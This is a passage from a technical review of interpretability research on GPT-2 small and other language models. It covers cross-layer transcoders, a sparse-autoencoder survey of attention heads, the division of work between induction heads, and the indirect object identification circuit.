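The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. If one feature has four decoder vectors of length 1, they form a joined vector of length 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active at an early layer, using it to write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. If training keeps only the $k$ most active features instead of using a penalty, the extra decoder vectors are not penalized at all.

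On GPT-2 small, the researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the prediction, but it would also happen if the CLT were working as intended, because merging a chain of copies of a feature moves that feature to the first layer of the chain.

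Their example from Gemma-2-2B is more telling. When that model continues a standard software licence with the word "sell", per-layer transcoders show features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT circuit, which looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the per-layer account could be wrong, since nobody knows the true circuit.

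One reader of the write-up asked why it matters how the answer is computed if a one-layer solution is always right. The researchers replied that people use CLTs to learn how the model reaches its answer. Another reader asked for inputs on which the toy CLT fails, such as values other than +1 and −1, which the researchers had not tried. A third had already tested the remedy that the write-up considers most promising, which is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this reader saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The trial was informal, but it suggests that the penalty may not be the whole cause.

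Ameisen and colleagues had described this risk. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph does not show. They hoped that reconstructing every layer's output would keep a CLT close to the original mechanism, but the toy CLT reconstructs every layer perfectly and still skips a step. Their experiments on real models support that hope better. A feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing it from the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, although predictions about changes many layers downstream were much worse.

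Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the model, so they are not a safe reference. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, using data in which one repeated input made up about 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced its answer, although the layer had memorised nothing. The feature disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives. Olah presents this result as preliminary. In larger models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features without a matching neuron vary between training runs.

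The CLT may have skipped a step in the greater-than circuit. In the older circuit, the preference for later years first appears at MLP9, but Goodfire's layer 8 features 425104 and 407684 already favour late answers. The analysis summed all of each feature's decoder vectors, so this preference might come mainly from the vectors for layers 9 and 10. If so, the CLT has attributed computation done by later MLPs to layer 8. Computing the logit attribution separately for each decoder vector would test this.

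### Scores from open tools

Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, training each on 100 million tokens with roughly the same number of parameters. On 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, but the difference was not dramatic. The replacement score does not always rise with prediction quality. Further training on GPT-2's output probabilities brought one set of per-layer transcoders closer to the model's predictions (the divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20), but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

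The replacement score also can't be used to detect skipped steps, and skipping steps may even raise it, because a shorter path has fewer points where errors can enter. On one prompt for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report nearly equal completeness for the CLT and the per-layer transcoders (0.80 and 0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Shorter paths would produce this pattern even if the original model didn't take them.

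Draye and colleagues give approximate figures for their library CLT-Forge that cover GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B together: 70–80% of variance explained, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. Their one GPT-2 example, the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. They report neither a greater-than graph nor an experiment testing whether GPT-2 itself takes the steps in the example.

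## What all 144 attention heads write

The studies so far replaced GPT-2 small's MLPs but kept its attention heads, which are identified in the circuits only by numbers such as 9.1. Kissane and colleagues used their attention output SAEs to describe what each of the 144 heads writes. They also estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, as head 10.2 is.

### Ten features for each head

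For each head, Kissane and colleagues ranked the features in its layer's SAE by the head's share of each feature's decoder norm, the weight-based measure described earlier, and took the top ten. This gave at most 1,440 features, about 0.4% of those in the twelve SAEs.

Robert Krzyzanowski, a co-author, read the dashboards of these features to find common themes. A dashboard is a page showing the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, a sample of weaker activations, the source tokens that contribute most, and the next tokens that the feature makes likelier. Krzyzanowski posted a first version of the results on March 6, 2024, under his username robertzk, as *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs*. He mostly did not know in advance which heads other researchers had studied, so his agreement with their results provides some independent evidence.

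### From single words to concepts and back

The features become more abstract up to about layer 9, then less so:

| Layers | Typical features | Example heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, two-token sequences, some verbs and parts of names | 0.1 (its top six features are all variants of "of"); 2.9 (an entity, followed by what it did) |
| 4–6 | Families of active verbs, descriptions of entities | 4.5 (how typical or extreme something is); 6.5 (phrases about reaching agreement) |
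| 7–8 | Reasons, time and distance, compound phrases | 7.9 ("just because", "for which", "we believe"); 8.5 ("either A or B", "neither C nor D") |
| 9 | Specific concepts | 9.2 (death, feminism, safety and others) |
| 10 | Physical properties, timing, things that might have happened | 10.5 ("if", "would", "until"); 10.6 (official titles) |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, two-token completions | 11.3 (long-range context) |

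The trend is loose, since head 0.9 already tracks long-range context such as headlines, and late layers still contain features for single tokens and web addresses. Apart from the induction heads, layers 5 and 6 were hard to interpret. Nobody measured abstraction, so the trend rests on one reader's impression, but it resembles the pattern Liu and Deng found in newer models, whose middle layers had fewer features with readable token lists.

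### Familiar heads and unfamiliar ones

Several families of features were traced to heads that earlier studies had named. Many layer 3 features fire when a token appears for the second time. They draw on the token's first occurrence, whereas an induction feature draws on the token after that occurrence. Head 3.0 contributes strongly to these layer 3 features, which make up eight of its top ten. An earlier study of how GPT-2 small completes names had labelled head 3.0 a duplicate token head.

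In layer 9, one feature fires in phrases like "aged 16 to", draws on "16" and raises the score of "17". Its decoder relies heavily on head 9.1, a known successor head (one that moves a sequence on to its next item). In the greater-than circuit, the same head brings the start year to the final token, where it mostly raises the score of the start year itself instead of the following number. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that successor heads also copy tokens, form acronyms and contribute to greater-than comparisons.

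Other late-layer features strongly promote one name and draw on its earlier occurrences. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, which the study of name completion called name mover heads, contribute most to these features. Kissane and colleagues found many of them among the first 30 randomly chosen features they read, and suggest that predicting names may be a surprisingly large part of what late attention layers do.

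The layer 10 dictionary also contains features that lower the score of a token that has already appeared. Head 10.7 contributes most to them, which agrees with *Copy Suppression*, an earlier study of that head alone. The study found that when earlier layers predict a token already in the text, head 10.7 lowers that token's score. It describes this as the head's main role across the whole training distribution and attributes 76.9% of the head's impact to it. The survey of all 144 heads reports no comparable figure for any head.

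Head 8.1 is newly described as a "preposition mover". All ten of its top features involve copying a preposition such as "with", "from" or "by" from earlier in the text. A layer 9 feature that predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half" surprised Kissane and colleagues. The model has to combine two conditions to make this prediction, a number and the words "and a", and they had expected an MLP to do that. But a head can also combine conditions, because its attention weight depends on both the current token and the source token.

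The matches with known heads show that the dictionaries capture real mechanisms, but they are weaker evidence about the other heads, because known roles are the easiest to recognise on a dashboard. The survey also missed some known roles. Several heads from the name-completion circuit had no relevant features in their top ten, perhaps because completing names is not their main function.

### How the estimate reaches 90%

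Krzyzanowski counted a head as a candidate for monosemanticity, meaning it has a single role, if all ten of its top features were closely related. Fourteen heads met this criterion, including 8.1 and head 4.11, whose features all concern the previous token. Another eight had one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. The other 118 heads, or 82%, had a more varied mix of features.

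The 90% figure includes every head except the fourteen classified as having a single role. If the eight heads with one or two exceptions are also counted as having a single role, the figure drops to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it doesn't. Features for a second role could rank below the top ten.

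They checked one head, 10.2, without SAEs. They made a set of prompts for each of its two apparent tasks, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and completing web addresses, then ablated each layer 10 head in turn. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in that layer.

This is good evidence that head 10.2 matters for two tasks that have little in common, but it doesn't establish how the head helps with either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what function it serves. The check also covers only one head, picked because its features suggested two clear roles, so it doesn't validate the classification of the other heads.

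### Is it really a lower bound?

The argument for a lower bound requires every apparent exception to be a real second role of the head. But Kissane and colleagues note that the SAE may have learned a misleading feature, or the reader may have missed a more abstract pattern that unites the ten features.

Head 5.10 illustrates the second problem. All its top features track the topic of a passage and promote words related to it, but some of the topics are unrelated to each other. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic, though Kissane and colleagues say one could also call it a monosemantic "context" head. Krzyzanowski marked head 9.0 as possibly monosemantic, and its features concern what is happening to time, where focus should be and what people do with their eyes. It is hard to see a rule that would group these three together but not the topics of head 5.10.

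Uninterpretable features are another source of exceptions. In a separate check of random features, Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80%. Suppose every head had only one role, each of its top ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, and the reader counted the rest as exceptions. Only 11% of heads would pass the strict test, about the same as the 10% that did. The fact that only fourteen heads passed is therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity on its own.

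The larger group of 118 heads is better evidence. Under the same assumptions, 68% of heads would have had at most two exceptions, but only 15% did. The assumptions are crude, because a head's top features may be easier or harder to interpret than random ones. Still, the gap is wide enough that most heads probably have several roles, at least at the level of description Krzyzanowski used.

Later work on a larger model shows that the level of description matters. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on general text. One early head attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of long words, and from one line break to an earlier one. The head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each of these behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

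Another head looked just as varied at first, and someone who read ten of its features would probably have called it polysemantic. It helps with multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, and a different set of features is active in each. But the head always copies content from the token it attends to, and it seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant. Its key weights map features for different kinds of relevant content close together, although those features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues think that this head is probably monosemantic, but are not fully convinced.

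The top-ten list can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a role that a head has. Dividing each dictionary evenly among its layer's heads gives every head in GPT-2 small more than 2,000 features. If a tenth of a head's features served a second role, a random sample of ten would miss that role 35% of the time. The top ten are sorted by share rather than sampled at random, which could make a miss more likely if one role produces features with higher shares. Luger and colleagues also point out that an SAE feature writes a single direction while a head can write to many, so a behaviour like succession gets divided among many features. Ten features for ten different numbers could fill the list and hide the head's other roles.

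The true share of polysemantic heads could be above or below 90%, depending on what counts as one role. He et al. cite the survey as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads, but a polysemantic head can still be understood, since a head with three clear roles counts as polysemantic.

### What the ranking leaves out

Ranking features by decoder share favours those that one head writes almost alone. Kissane and colleagues chose this ranking to find the features most specific to each head, and they acknowledge that it misses behaviour that several heads produce together. For example, the layer 2 "Dave" feature is spread so evenly across heads that it would probably not rank in any head's top ten. The survey therefore doesn't fully describe what a whole attention layer does.

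For some heads, even the top features have only a small share of their decoder in that head's slice. Krzyzanowski described head 1.8 as tracking long-range context, but with very weak attribution. When most of a feature's decoder lies in other heads' slices, the feature may reflect what those heads do. An unrelated feature in the list is then weaker evidence that the head has a second role.

The share also compares slice lengths before the output matrix $W_O$, which can stretch one slice and shrink another, so a head could have the longest slice and still add little of the feature to the residual stream. The head's effect on the model's behaviour also depends on what later layers read. The team compared the ranking with one based on how much of a feature's activation each head explains in real text. The two mostly agreed for the heads they checked, but head 8.5 was an exception, and the team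 recommends the activation-based measure for repeating the survey.

Researchers still disagree about how often attention heads share a feature. The "Which" feature in the earlier two-layer model drew on three heads, each explaining more than 10% of the variance in its activation. He et al. replaced attention layers with thousands of small, sparsely active heads and found that about 25% of the new heads were spread over several of the original ones. Luger et al., however, know of no confirmed case of heads sharing a feature in a real language model.

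They use a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are examined together. He and colleagues describe a unit that copies the word "you" and is split almost evenly between two heads of Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. But both heads are recognisable induction heads, so the example shows shared work but does not meet this standard.

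### Starting from a feature instead of a head

Batson, Chen and Jones worked in the opposite direction, starting from one feature and looking for the heads that use it. Their note appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) in the same month as the first version of the survey. Their model had 18 layers, with an SAE on the residual stream at layer 9.

They ran the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and calculated which features at "Jordan" did most to make the model prefer "basketball" to "golf". One feature clearly stood out, and it fires on basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard". They then computed, for each head,

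$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(W_{OV}\,d\right)$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The larger the gap between the scores of "basketball" and "golf", the more the head would help if it attended to "Jordan".

Many heads had a large gap, and the five largest gaps were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads turned a baseball feature into baseball words and a tennis feature into tennis words. This suggests that they more generally retrieve an athlete's sport, which the model has already stored at the athlete's name by layer 9.

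This measure is easier to interpret than the length of a decoder slice because it gives the head's direct effect on particular predictions. It also finds groups of heads that do the same job, which the survey's ranking tends to exclude. However, it covers only one job, and the same heads could have many others. It also assumes that the head attends to the name, and Batson, Chen and Jones report no ablations of the heads they found. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in this series like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

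## Why GPT-2 small has several induction heads

In the survey of all 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues labeled 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 as induction heads and 7.2 as a non-standard one, even though a single head could in principle perform induction. They used SAE features to look for a difference between the two in layer 5 and found that head 5.1 responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row repeat, while one repeated token is usually enough for head 5.5.

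### How induction works

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". A bare "N" could continue in many ways, such as "Nancy", but after the earlier "Nathan" the model gives "athan" a much higher probability. In general, induction predicts token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

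The simplest mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and adds the information "A came just before" to B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, the query of a later head, the induction head, matches the key at B because of that information, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 is a previous-token head, and *Talking Heads* (2024) examines how its output enters the keys of induction head 5.5.

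One such pair would be enough, yet language models usually have many induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored the heads in models of many sizes. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most of the induction heads were in the first half of the network.

The usual test for induction heads may make them look more alike than they are. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes names, used sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Random tokens are a good choice because the model cannot predict them from what it knows about English. But from the tenth token of the second copy onward, at least the last ten tokens match the first copy, so a head that requires a long match could score as well as a head that needs only a single repeated token.

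### Testing the "board" feature

The best-studied induction feature, the "board" feature described earlier, comes from a two-layer model, not from GPT-2 small. It fires when a token that previously came just before "board" appears again. Kissane and colleagues tested whether it fires only when this happens (specificity) and whether it fires every time (sensitivity).

The researchers compared the feature with a simple test for the pattern and also checked its specificity by testing two rival descriptions. If the feature detected induction for any token, it would fire throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" was due. If it simply signalled that "board" was likely, it would fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board". It fired there only when the sentence had already mentioned a chalkboard.

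To test sensitivity, they searched one million tokens and found 68 false negatives, where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because induction favoured another token more strongly. In one piece of code, for example, an opening bracket and quotation mark come before "board" once and before "on" in the lines that follow.

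The number 68 is hard to interpret because Kissane and colleagues do not say how often the pattern occurred in the million tokens. Judging by their explanation of the misses, the feature seems to fire when induction makes "board" a likely next token, not at every literal repeat.

The feature's input also fits the induction mechanism. Most of the variation in its activation comes from what head 1.6, the head responsible for the feature, copies from earlier "board" tokens. For activations above 5, those tokens explain over 99.9% of the variation.

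To find similar features, the researchers selected those with at least 60% of their decoder norm in head 1.6's slice. This gave the 586 candidates mentioned earlier, about 5% of the live features. For each one, they took the token it promotes most and checked whether the feature was inactive before that token's first appearance and active when the same pair of tokens recurred. About three quarters of the candidates (450) passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little of their decoder norm in that slice. The model therefore has a large family of induction features.

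### Two heads in layer 5

Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the largest decoder shares for each of two heads in GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. Several of the features for 5.1 fired only where a longer stretch of text repeated. For example, both heads have a feature that predicts a hyphen. In the strongest example for 5.1's feature, four tokens in a row matched the earlier passage, compared with only one for 5.5's.

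The prefix is the sequence of matching tokens. In "A B … A", the prefix has length 1 and induction predicts B. In "A B C … A B", it has length 2 and induction predicts C. Kissane and colleagues call a prefix long if it has at least two tokens. They suspected that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes and head 5.5 in short ones, and tested this in four ways without using the SAEs.

The main measure was the induction score, the average attention that a head gives to the token that induction predicts. The researchers generated prompts from random tokens, with repeated prefixes of different lengths, and computed the score for each length. They also measured each head's direct logit attribution to the correct next token. Finally, they looked through a random sample of the training text for places where a head gave a token an attention weight of at least 0.3, to see what kind of repeat the head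 was responding to.

The fourth test was an intervention that replaced the second A with a random token in real passages of the form "A B C … A B". The second B still matched the first, but the matching prefix was now only one token long.

| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, prefix of 1 | Below 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| Induction score on random tokens, long prefix | Above 0.7 | Somewhat higher than for a prefix of 1 |
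| Direct effect on the correct token's logit as the prefix grows | Rises sharply | Roughly constant |
| Repeats it mostly attends to in real text | Long prefix | Prefix of 1 |
| Induction score when the intervention shortens the prefix to 1 | Falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | Still 0.43 |

These results are much stronger evidence than the features alone. The hypothesis is about when a head attends, which the tests measure directly, while the features describe what the head writes. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after reading the features, and they read just ten per head. The tests could have contradicted the pattern, and they don't depend on whether the SAE split the layer's output sensibly.

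The intervention is the most convincing of the four. Long repeats in ordinary text tend to occur in passages that are also alike in other ways, such as subject or layout, and a head could be responding to those similarities instead. Replacing one token leaves nearly all of them unchanged. A random word in the middle of a sentence might disrupt any head, but head 5.5 kept attending to the predicted token in the same edited passages.

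In real text, single tokens repeat much more often than longer sequences, so even a head with no preference for prefix length would mostly match prefixes of length 1. The result for 5.5 is therefore unsurprising. The result for 5.1 is more informative because that head mostly attends to the rarer, longer prefixes.

The tests show what each head responds to and how it directly affects the logits. None of them removed either head, so they don't show how much worse GPT-2 small would predict long repeats without head 5.1. Later induction heads might make up for much of the loss.

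The division makes sense as a way to predict text. Many words can follow a common word such as "the", so one earlier occurrence is weak evidence for what comes next. Two or three matching words are much better evidence. With separate heads, the model can add a modest boost for any repeat and a further one for a longer repeat. This would explain why two heads are useful, but nobody has shown that training produced them for this reason.

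### Do other induction heads divide the work?

Kissane and colleagues did not report the same tests for heads 6.9, 7.2 or 7.10, so their answer covers only two of GPT-2 small's induction heads. They did see signs of both kinds of head in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier studied two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs and found that both did long-prefix induction, so not every model learns this specialisation.

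In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) made a much broader measurement in another model, examining all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. He compared the attention a token received when it followed a matching prefix with the head's average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, weighted by how much attention they give, the ratio was 1.71 for a prefix of one token, 3.80 for two and 4.6 for three or more. Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for a single matching token, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches, five showed no clear change and one responded less strongly.

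In Mistral-7B, most heads that respond strongly to short matches respond even more strongly to longer ones. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, since 5.5's induction score also rises with prefix length. The measures also differ. A score of 0.7 cannot grow by a factor of 1.5, because attention weights cannot exceed 1. Oskin selected the 107 heads by their response to a single token, so he may have left out the heads most like 5.1. He also removed no heads, so his results describe only attention.

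Other studies suggest that induction heads can specialize in ways unrelated to prefix length. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, this last head almost stopped attending to it, so its attention must depend on more than the current token.

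*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* instead separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy a word's meaning, which helps with translation. Some heads do both. Nobody has tested whether GPT-2 small's remaining induction heads differ in either way, although the prompts for such a test are easy to build.

### How a head could measure prefix length

The SAE features also don't show how head 5.1 detects a longer match, because that depends on the head's QK circuit and an attention output SAE describes only what the layer has already gathered. The two-head mechanism above can't detect a longer match because it compares only the current token with the one before B. For a two-token match, the query must also carry information about the previous token, and the key must also carry information about the token two places before B.

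Experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that induction heads in their two-layer model do use such information. They restricted what the heads could read and measured how much of the heads' effect on the loss remained, on a scale where 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. When the heads' queries depended only on the current token, 72.6% remained. When the keys depended only on the token just before, 55.8% remained. Restricting queries, keys and values together left 48.6%. So the simple mechanism explains only part of the heads' effect, and the keys account for the largest part of what it misses.

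The sudden jump in 5.1's induction score doesn't require a special test for two-token matches. Suppose each matching token adds to the attention score $s$ of the predicted token, and all other tokens together have a weight of 20 before normalisation. The head's attention to the predicted token is then

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+20}$$

If each match adds 2 to the attention score, one match gives an attention weight of 0.27 and two give 0.73, similar to the change in head 5.1. If the first match adds 4 and the second only 0.5, the weights are 0.73 and 0.82, more like head 5.5. These values are invented, but they show that the two heads could use the same mechanism with different strengths.

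*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, an undated two-week project, studied the QK side directly by training SAEs on the queries and keys of head 5.1. Query features were usually of the form "I am X" and key features of the form "I follow X". The simple mechanism needs these features, and neither form includes a second matching token. The project did not find a clear difference between GPT-2 small's induction heads.

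This null result is weak evidence against specialisation, because the SAEs worked poorly on GPT-2 small. On the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", head 5.1 gave "urs" an attention weight of 0.63, but only 0.13 when the SAE reconstructions replaced its queries and keys. The weight may have dropped because the features missed information about earlier tokens.

Head 5.1 attends strongly to "urs" (0.63), even though the matching prefix is short by the definition above. Only "D" matches exactly, since "Mrs" comes before it the first time and "Mr" the second. Perhaps the head treats "Mr" and "Mrs" as a partial match, in which case counting identical tokens only approximates what it responds to. One prompt cannot settle this, but swapping "Mrs" for an unrelated word would be a simple test.

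A method from Luger and colleagues could help. It splits an attention score into a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they applied it to an induction head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, and the OV circuit then copied the line break as in ordinary induction. For head 5.1, the same calculation could show whether a pair of features for the previous token adds to the score, and whether "Mr" and "Mrs" count as a match.

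## Indirect object identification with attention output autoencoders

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit that performs it is the best known in the model. It includes several heads discussed earlier, such as induction head 5.5 and name movers 9.6 and 9.9. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit from head to head but could not fully identify the information that some heads pass to others. Kissane and colleagues later used their attention SAEs to identify that information.

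### The circuit of attention heads

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Each template comes in two orders. In the BABA order, the repeated name comes first, as in the example above. In the ABBA order, it comes second, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary" in both examples.

The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

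To find the heads responsible, the researchers started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, using replacement prompts that contained three different names. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Attend from | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | The first "John" |
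| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final token | The second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final token | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | The final token | Varies |

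At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads add the information that this name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the final token, where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name they attend to. The negative name movers lower that name's score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

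The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference with every other head mean-ablated, but this doesn't show that the account is complete. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference.

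### Token signal and position signal

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the first "John" but attend mostly to the second, so the information about the first "John" must already be present at the second.

To find out what it consists of, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered prompts. Some of these prompts had other names in the same order, and some had the first two names swapped. The researchers concluded that the heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name stands there. A simple sum describes the results well:

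$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $T$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the signal points to "Mary". With unrelated names in the original order, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. With the correct name but a reversed position, it gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

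The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Reversing it in their output had at least 88% of the effect of reversing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name in their output while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

The position signal does not depend on absolute position, since the logit difference stayed at 3.57 when the researchers added a longer opening to the prompts from which they took the S-inhibition output. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to represent mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but said they did not have a complete answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) later interpreted the signal differently, as one that makes the name movers avoid either the first or the second name in the opening clause.

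The original prompts cannot separate these possibilities because all 15 templates join the two names with "and". Swapping the names therefore changes three things at once: which name comes first, how far "John" is from its repetition, and which side of "and" "John" is on.

### Splicing the SAEs into the task

Before looking for features, Kissane and colleagues checked whether their SAEs preserve the information needed for the task. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction and measured the logit difference. They also measured the KL divergence, which shows how far the probabilities across all possible next tokens moved from the intact model's. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar test and also compared SAEs with supervised features on this task.

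| Layers | Effect of splicing in one SAE |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Logit difference stays close to the original |
| 0, 7 and 8 | Logit difference drops noticeably |
| 9 to 11 | Logit difference rises, but the KL divergence is relatively high |

The late SAEs raise the logit difference but also seem to damage the model, judging by the KL divergence. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, heads that normally lower the score of "Mary". If a reconstruction leaves out one of these heads, the logit difference goes up because part of the computation is missing.

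The layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, more than any of the other eleven, but still harms this task, so a high general accuracy score does not guarantee that an SAE preserves performance on a specific task. The layer 1 SAE recovers only 78%, the second-lowest figure, and passes. However, layer 1 contains none of the 26 heads, so this pass is not very informative.

The researchers also spliced in SAEs for several layers at once, grouping the layers by the heads they contain. Task performance was again preserved for the pairs with the previous token heads (layers 2 and 4) and the main induction heads (5 and 6). It was not preserved for the groups with the duplicate token heads (0 and 3), the S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) and the name movers (9 to 11). Layer 0 was probably the cause in the duplicate token group.

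Kissane and colleagues therefore could not trace the whole circuit using features. They suggest that the middle layers use general features, such as one for repeated tokens, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. These name features would be numerous and rarely active, which would make them hard for an SAE to learn. They did not test this explanation.

### Three features at the second "John"

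The position signal comes from layers where the SAEs mostly work, so the researchers could still use them to look for it. They started with layer 5. On each prompt, they wrote the layer's output as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error, then set one feature at a time to zero at the second "John".

Hundreds of features fired there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had comparatively little effect. Features 7515 and 27535 mattered most on BABA prompts, and feature 44256 on ABBA prompts. The same three stood out when the researchers changed only the path from each feature to the values of the S-inhibition heads, so these features feed the heads that pass the signal on.

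The passages on which the three features fire suggest that they represent repeated tokens that earlier appeared next to "and". Features 7515 and 27535 fire when the earlier occurrence came just before "and", and feature 44256 fires when it came just after. All three come mainly from head 5.5. A map of that head's attention would show only what looks like induction in both orders.

Ordinary induction may fully explain the BABA features. They play the same role for "and" that the "board" feature plays for "board". Head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", which is "and" in the BABA order, and copies it. Later heads can use this as a sign that "John" was the first of the two names. Wang and colleagues were puzzled that induction heads supplied position information in this circuit, but did not investigate how.

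The ABBA feature requires an additional step, because the token after the first "John" in ABBA prompts is "went". Some earlier component must have added information to the residual stream at "went" that the preceding name followed "and". Kissane and colleagues did not trace how this happens.

The researchers found related features in two other layers, again by looking for those whose removal mattered most rather than by searching for "and". Layer 6 has one for repeated tokens and one for repeated names that earlier preceded "and". Feature 7803 in layer 3 is described as responding to tokens that previously came before "and" or "or". In the example passages, however, the conjunction comes before the token's earlier occurrence, so the description seems to be a mistake.

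### Testing the role of "and" without the SAEs

Kissane and colleagues hypothesized from these features that the position signal depends only on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They tested this with interventions that don't use SAEs. In each test, they ran the normal prompt but replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt.

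The first altered prompt differed in three ways:

1. Random names replaced both names.
2. Filler text such as "It was a nice day" came before the sentence, which changed the absolute position of every name.
3. More filler stood between the two occurrences of the repeated name, which changed the distance between them.

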